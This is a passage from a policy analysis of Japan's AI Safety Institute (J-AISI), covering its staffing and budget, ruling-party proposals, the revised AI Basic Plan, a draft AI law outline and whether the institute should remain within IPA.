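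By October 2026, however, J-AISI had published a test of how well AI models develop code for cyberattacks. Akinai cites average scores of 2.80 out of 16 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. J-AISI judged the ability of models with public weights, such as GLM-5.2, to be "limited". The test is the best evidence that J-AISI has moved beyond guides since the Cabinet Office's assessment, because it measures a dangerous ability and compares named models. It is not evidence that J-AISI had early access, at least to GLM-5.2, since anyone can download a model with public weights. There is also no public sign that the test came out of the memorandum with Anthropic.

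J-AISI's partners are building their own testing capacity. On 14 October 2026, NICT and two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, announced that they would put into practical use a platform that automatically and repeatedly tests generative AI with awkward questions. They hope to have it running in fiscal 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). J-AISI may be able to use it, but the people who know how to run it will work at NICT and the two companies.

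## Plans to enlarge the institute and change who is responsible for it

The government wants to expand J-AISI to several times its present size. In a paper of 7 April 2026, the Cabinet Office counted 31 people at the institute and compared that number with the staff numbers of the British and American institutes.

| Country | Staff | Target | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 31 | 60, then 100 | 380 million yen (supplementary budget, fiscal 2024) |
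| Britain | More than 200 | 300 | £100 million to start with |
| United States | About 30 | 80 | $10 million (fiscal 2024) |

J-AISI's staff count of 31 includes people who also hold a post at IPA or RIKEN, so it has less working time than 31 full-time staff would provide. But the count leaves out researchers at the partner institutes, who do a good part of the work J-AISI publishes. Only 90 of the British staff are specialists, and the American figures date from 2024. The budgets are even harder to compare, because Japan's figure is a single top-up and Britain's is a founding sum, not a year's spending.

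These plans do not close the gap with Britain, but there may be no gap in headcount with the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the American centre in November 2026 as "tiny" and without a permanent leader.

No official staff total for J-AISI newer than the count of 31 seems to be public. J-AISI's recruitment guide gave 35 for December 2025, so the two counts probably used different rules. In September 2026, 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) put evaluation staff at 200 in Britain, 34 in the United States and 6 in South Korea. The Korean number covers only people who do technical evaluations, so comparing it with Japan's 31 would be misleading.

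### The ruling party's proposals

On 19 December 2025, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party issued five urgent proposals for J-AISI. The subcommittee wanted AI developers around the world to commission J-AISI to test their most advanced models before release. J-AISI would rely on other agencies and companies at first and build up its own testing later. The subcommittee also wanted J-AISI to get better at evaluating cybersecurity.

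Its first proposal was to quickly double the staff from about 30 to 60, with Britain's institute as the benchmark. This addresses the staff shortage that METI and the Cabinet Office blame for J-AISI's limited abilities. A week earlier, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported that the draft AI Basic Plan, the government's main AI strategy, would double the staff "immediately". The cabinet adopted that plan on 23 December. By April 2026, J-AISI was hiring AI specialists, mainly researchers.

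The party also asked every ministry to lend J-AISI staff, and ministries that deal with digital policy to lend several. This would help with the shortage and give each ministry its own people who understand AI safety. In April, the Cabinet Office was arranging 13 secondments of one or two years, to begin by about July:

- five people for industry guidelines, data quality and certification;
- three for AI security and national security;
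- three for planning, contracts and personnel;
- one for work with foreign institutes;
- one to survey how people use AI, including improper uses.

Even if all 13 arrived, J-AISI would need another 16 people to reach 60. The Cabinet Office had mid-ranking officials in mind. They can run contracts and draft guidelines, but probably few of them can test an advanced model, so J-AISI still has to find most of its technical staff elsewhere.

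The third proposal would let J-AISI hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, instead of through IPA, and pay them more than civil servants earn. One expert consulted by the government warned that companies that train AI specialists lose them to firms with higher salaries, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper from April 2026. The paper proposes making time at J-AISI good for a researcher's career, but it includes no new pay rule.

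Britain's experience suggests that this could work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. But that institute also has early access to the newest models, a strong attraction for researchers, and J-AISI has less to offer in place of money.

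The fourth proposal would make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for J-AISI's work and have both it and METI pay J-AISI a stable operating grant. Joint responsibility would address the split between the ministries that set J-AISI's policy and METI, which oversees its host. It would require a change in the law, presumably to IPA's own statute, as when the Digital Agency became IPA's second overseer in 2025. In April, the Cabinet Office planned to look into both measures by the end of spring, but no decision on either seems to have followed.

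The second part is about J-AISI's reliance on supplementary budgets, and so far the government has mainly provided a much larger one. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside 8.8 billion yen for strengthening J-AISI, about 23 times the previous year's figure. It covers the work on AI agents and robots, ways of checking Japanese-language output, and preparations for testing advanced models before release. Supplementary funding can pay for tools and studies, but it is a poor basis for permanent jobs.

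The last proposal was for Japan to host an international AI summit soon. The prime minister gave instructions to do this the same day, and in November 2026 the government was still aiming for an early date.

### A goal of 200 and a roadmap to 100

On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, comparable to Britain's, but set no deadline. She gave the task to Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, and Akazawa, the METI minister, who were to bring in people from industry, universities and every ministry.

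Under the roadmap in the Cabinet Office's April paper, J-AISI would have 60 people in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100, half the prime minister's number, by fiscal 2028. If it kept adding 20 people a year, the pace the roadmap implies after fiscal 2026, it would not reach 200 until fiscal 2033.

The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, since the goal has no date and the roadmap covers only three years. But the roadmap is probably the better guide to what the government expects to achieve. Experts who commented on the plans had urged the government to set priorities that fit J-AISI's resources.

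Even 100 people would have a lot to do. Over the three years, J-AISI is supposed to build a place to test AI and use it to check, among other things, whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons. It is also supposed to evaluate deepfakes and copyright infringement, propose international standards, help turn a study of certification into a working scheme, and share information about security incidents. Some of the experts also hoped it would calm public fears about AI. Another expert doubted that J-AISI had the resources for this and suggested the Cabinet Office's AI team could do it instead, according to the discussion paper.

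The experts also disagreed about how much national security work J-AISI should do. One thought it should stick to technical support. Another wanted J-AISI to combine work for the public, companies and government, because Japan has too few specialists to spread across three places. The choice affects how many people J-AISI needs and what kind, since staff who handle security information may need clearance.

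### What the revised AI Basic Plan adds

The government began revising its AI Basic Plan within months of adopting it. The draft of the second plan, from after 24 June 2026, calls for J-AISI to become stronger still. It assigns J-AISI four kinds of work:

- guidelines for the safety and security of AI, including agents;
- active evaluation of high-performance AI, to prevent threats to the nation's safety;
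- collecting and sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents from around the world;
- international standards.

The second of these goes further than the first plan, which referred more generally to evaluating AI models. Under a separate passage on cybersecurity, J-AISI is also to evaluate how capable AI models are in that field. J-AISI's published test of models' ability to write attack code closely matches this task.

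The draft also calls for a system that feeds J-AISI's results into rules, guidelines and how ministries work. This change is less noticeable but may matter more in practice, because without it J-AISI could publish a report of a dangerous ability in a model and no ministry would have to respond.

The draft drops the first plan's commitment to double the staff and its reference to Britain as a benchmark. It promises more staff, especially technical experts, but gives no number. The April roadmap may have made a number unnecessary, or officials may not have wanted to commit the cabinet to one. The passages on J-AISI also don't mention shared oversight or a stable grant. They name the Cabinet Office as the lead ministry for strengthening J-AISI, with METI and the communications ministry alongside it, but leading the policy doesn't make the Cabinet Office legally responsible for the agency that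 carries it out.

The government has acted on at least one other part of the draft, which called for a reorganised council to push AI and digital reform across ministries. Such a council first met on 22 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. This does not show that the cabinet approved the passages on J-AISI unchanged, so it is safer to treat their wording as a draft.

### A possible role in law

Japan's AI Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025, gives the government little power over companies. Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and offer guidance and advice. The Act sets no penalties, and some companies have not cooperated with the government's inquiries.

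A Cabinet Office working group began to review the law on 28 October 2026. Its draft of 11 November included safety duties, reporting, recommendations and orders, and left J-AISI's role as a question for discussion, as 日本時事新聞 reported. A week later, J-AISI was in the outline itself. The outline of 18 November, also covered by 日本時事新聞, lists five things for the law to include:

1. a duty on companies to take measures against AI risks;
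2. a duty to report serious harm, and a government power to demand reports;
3. government powers to recommend safety measures and to order them;
4. penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order;
5. a larger role for J-AISI.

The duties would apply to companies, including foreign ones, that provide high-performance AI as a service, if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. The group is concerned with AI that could help with cyberattacks or terrorism using chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with most other risks.

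The penalties would be "indirect". A company would face one only if it refused to do what the government asked of it after it developed a dangerous model or failed to take precautions. The outline is not quite consistent about what kind of refusal would lead to a penalty. Its list mentions orders, but its explanation refers to companies that ignore recommendations. The final text will need to specify whether ignoring a recommendation is enough.

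The outline has no performance threshold, maximum penalty or date for a bill, and it does not explain what J-AISI's larger role would be. No later draft seems to be public. The new reform council plans to work out after the new year how to strengthen AI governance, so a bill before 2027 looks unlikely.

The choice of threshold could greatly affect J-AISI's job. The EU, California and some other American states use the amount of computation used to train a model. At the Japanese group's first meeting, one member argued that a measure of what models can do is also necessary, because the computation they need will fall. If the government accepts this, someone will have to measure models' capabilities, and J-AISI is the obvious candidate. It would then help decide which companies the law covers, which is very different from writing voluntary guides.

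A legal role would not necessarily give J-AISI access to models before their release. None of the five items includes a right to such access. Britain's institute has no legal power to demand it either and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Google asked the Japanese working group to avoid duties that apply before release. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group it supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation to count in several countries, which would help J-AISI only if foreign governments trusted its tests.

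### Should the institute stay in IPA?

None of the party's five proposals would move J-AISI out of IPA, and neither the Cabinet Office's April paper nor the draft plan suggests doing so. Much of the case for and against IPA as host is therefore inferred from what officials say about other matters.

Cybersecurity is IPA's strongest claim to hosting the institute. On 23 October 2026, Akazawa announced that METI would set up a team of "white hackers" at IPA in November, according to 日本時事新聞's *経産相、IPAにホワイトハッカーチームを11月中に設置へ AIで模擬攻撃し弱点探す* (2026). The team would use high-performance AI in test attacks on companies' systems, to find weak points before criminals do. Akazawa reasoned that defenders have to guard everything because an attacker needs to find only one hole. He stressed that the team was not for "active cyber defence", which is the responsibility of the Cabinet Secretariat, the police and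 the defence ministry. He gave no size or budget for the team, and IPA had not announced its creation by 1 November.

Such a team would have good reason to work with J-AISI, which measures how well AI models can attack computer systems, an ability the team would use. On 26 October, Takaichi told ministries to speed up their own AI-based vulnerability checks, drawing on J-AISI's expertise. Sharing a host should make it easier for the team and J-AISI to exchange findings, but it could also make them compete for the same few specialists.

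IPA's contracting staff are another advantage. A new agency would first need a legal basis, an accounts department and procurement rules. Moving J-AISI now would probably delay the testing work that the government says is most urgent.

IPA also knows how to bring companies, experts and ministries together. It publishes the minutes of an expert group that is revising the list of AI risks in the government's business guidelines, work directly relevant to J-AISI's guides. However, the group has not been very open. The secretariat kept its explanatory papers private for all three meetings held between August and October 2026, as 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports.

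The strongest objection to IPA as host is that different bodies hold control and responsibility. The party proposes joint oversight by the Cabinet Office, which would help without moving anyone. Neither this nor a move to another agency would give J-AISI authority over researchers at NICT or RIKEN. One expert on the government's panel wanted to strengthen J-AISI as the centre for people and budgets that are now scattered, without transferring everything to it.

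Pay is a more practical problem, and a different legal form might solve it. Germany decided in June 2026 to found its own institute, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) links pay and flexibility to the case for making it a GmbH, a limited company. Japan could instead write an exception for J-AISI's specialists into IPA's pay rules. That would be simpler, though IPA's own security experts might reasonably ask for the same exception.

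J-AISI's dependence on METI is harder to fix while the institute remains inside IPA. For fiscal 2027, ministries have requested 2.94 trillion yen for AI, nearly six times this year's initial budget, according to a headline in 日本時事新聞. The largest item is 896.4 billion yen for METI to develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. The headline gives no figure for J-AISI. METI would be funding Japanese models while overseeing the agency that hosts J-AISI, which would probably test them. A grant from the Cabinet Office would reduce J-AISI's dependence on METI, but METI would still oversee IPA.

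J-AISI would still be open to political influence if it moved into a ministry. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology ministry, so it is formally closer to ministers than J-AISI is. In the United States, staff at the government's AI centre have been reporting to the White House, and ABC News found that this had raised concerns about their independence. IPA's separate legal status gives J-AISI at least some protection from such influence.

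For now, the case for keeping J-AISI in IPA looks stronger, provided that the government changes the pay rules and makes the Cabinet Office jointly responsible. The AI Act could change that if J-AISI's tests become grounds for orders against companies. Those companies may then have to hand over trade secrets to an agency that also invests in the chip industry and works closely with their competitors. This would make it much easier to justify a separate body, or at least strict legal separation within IPA.
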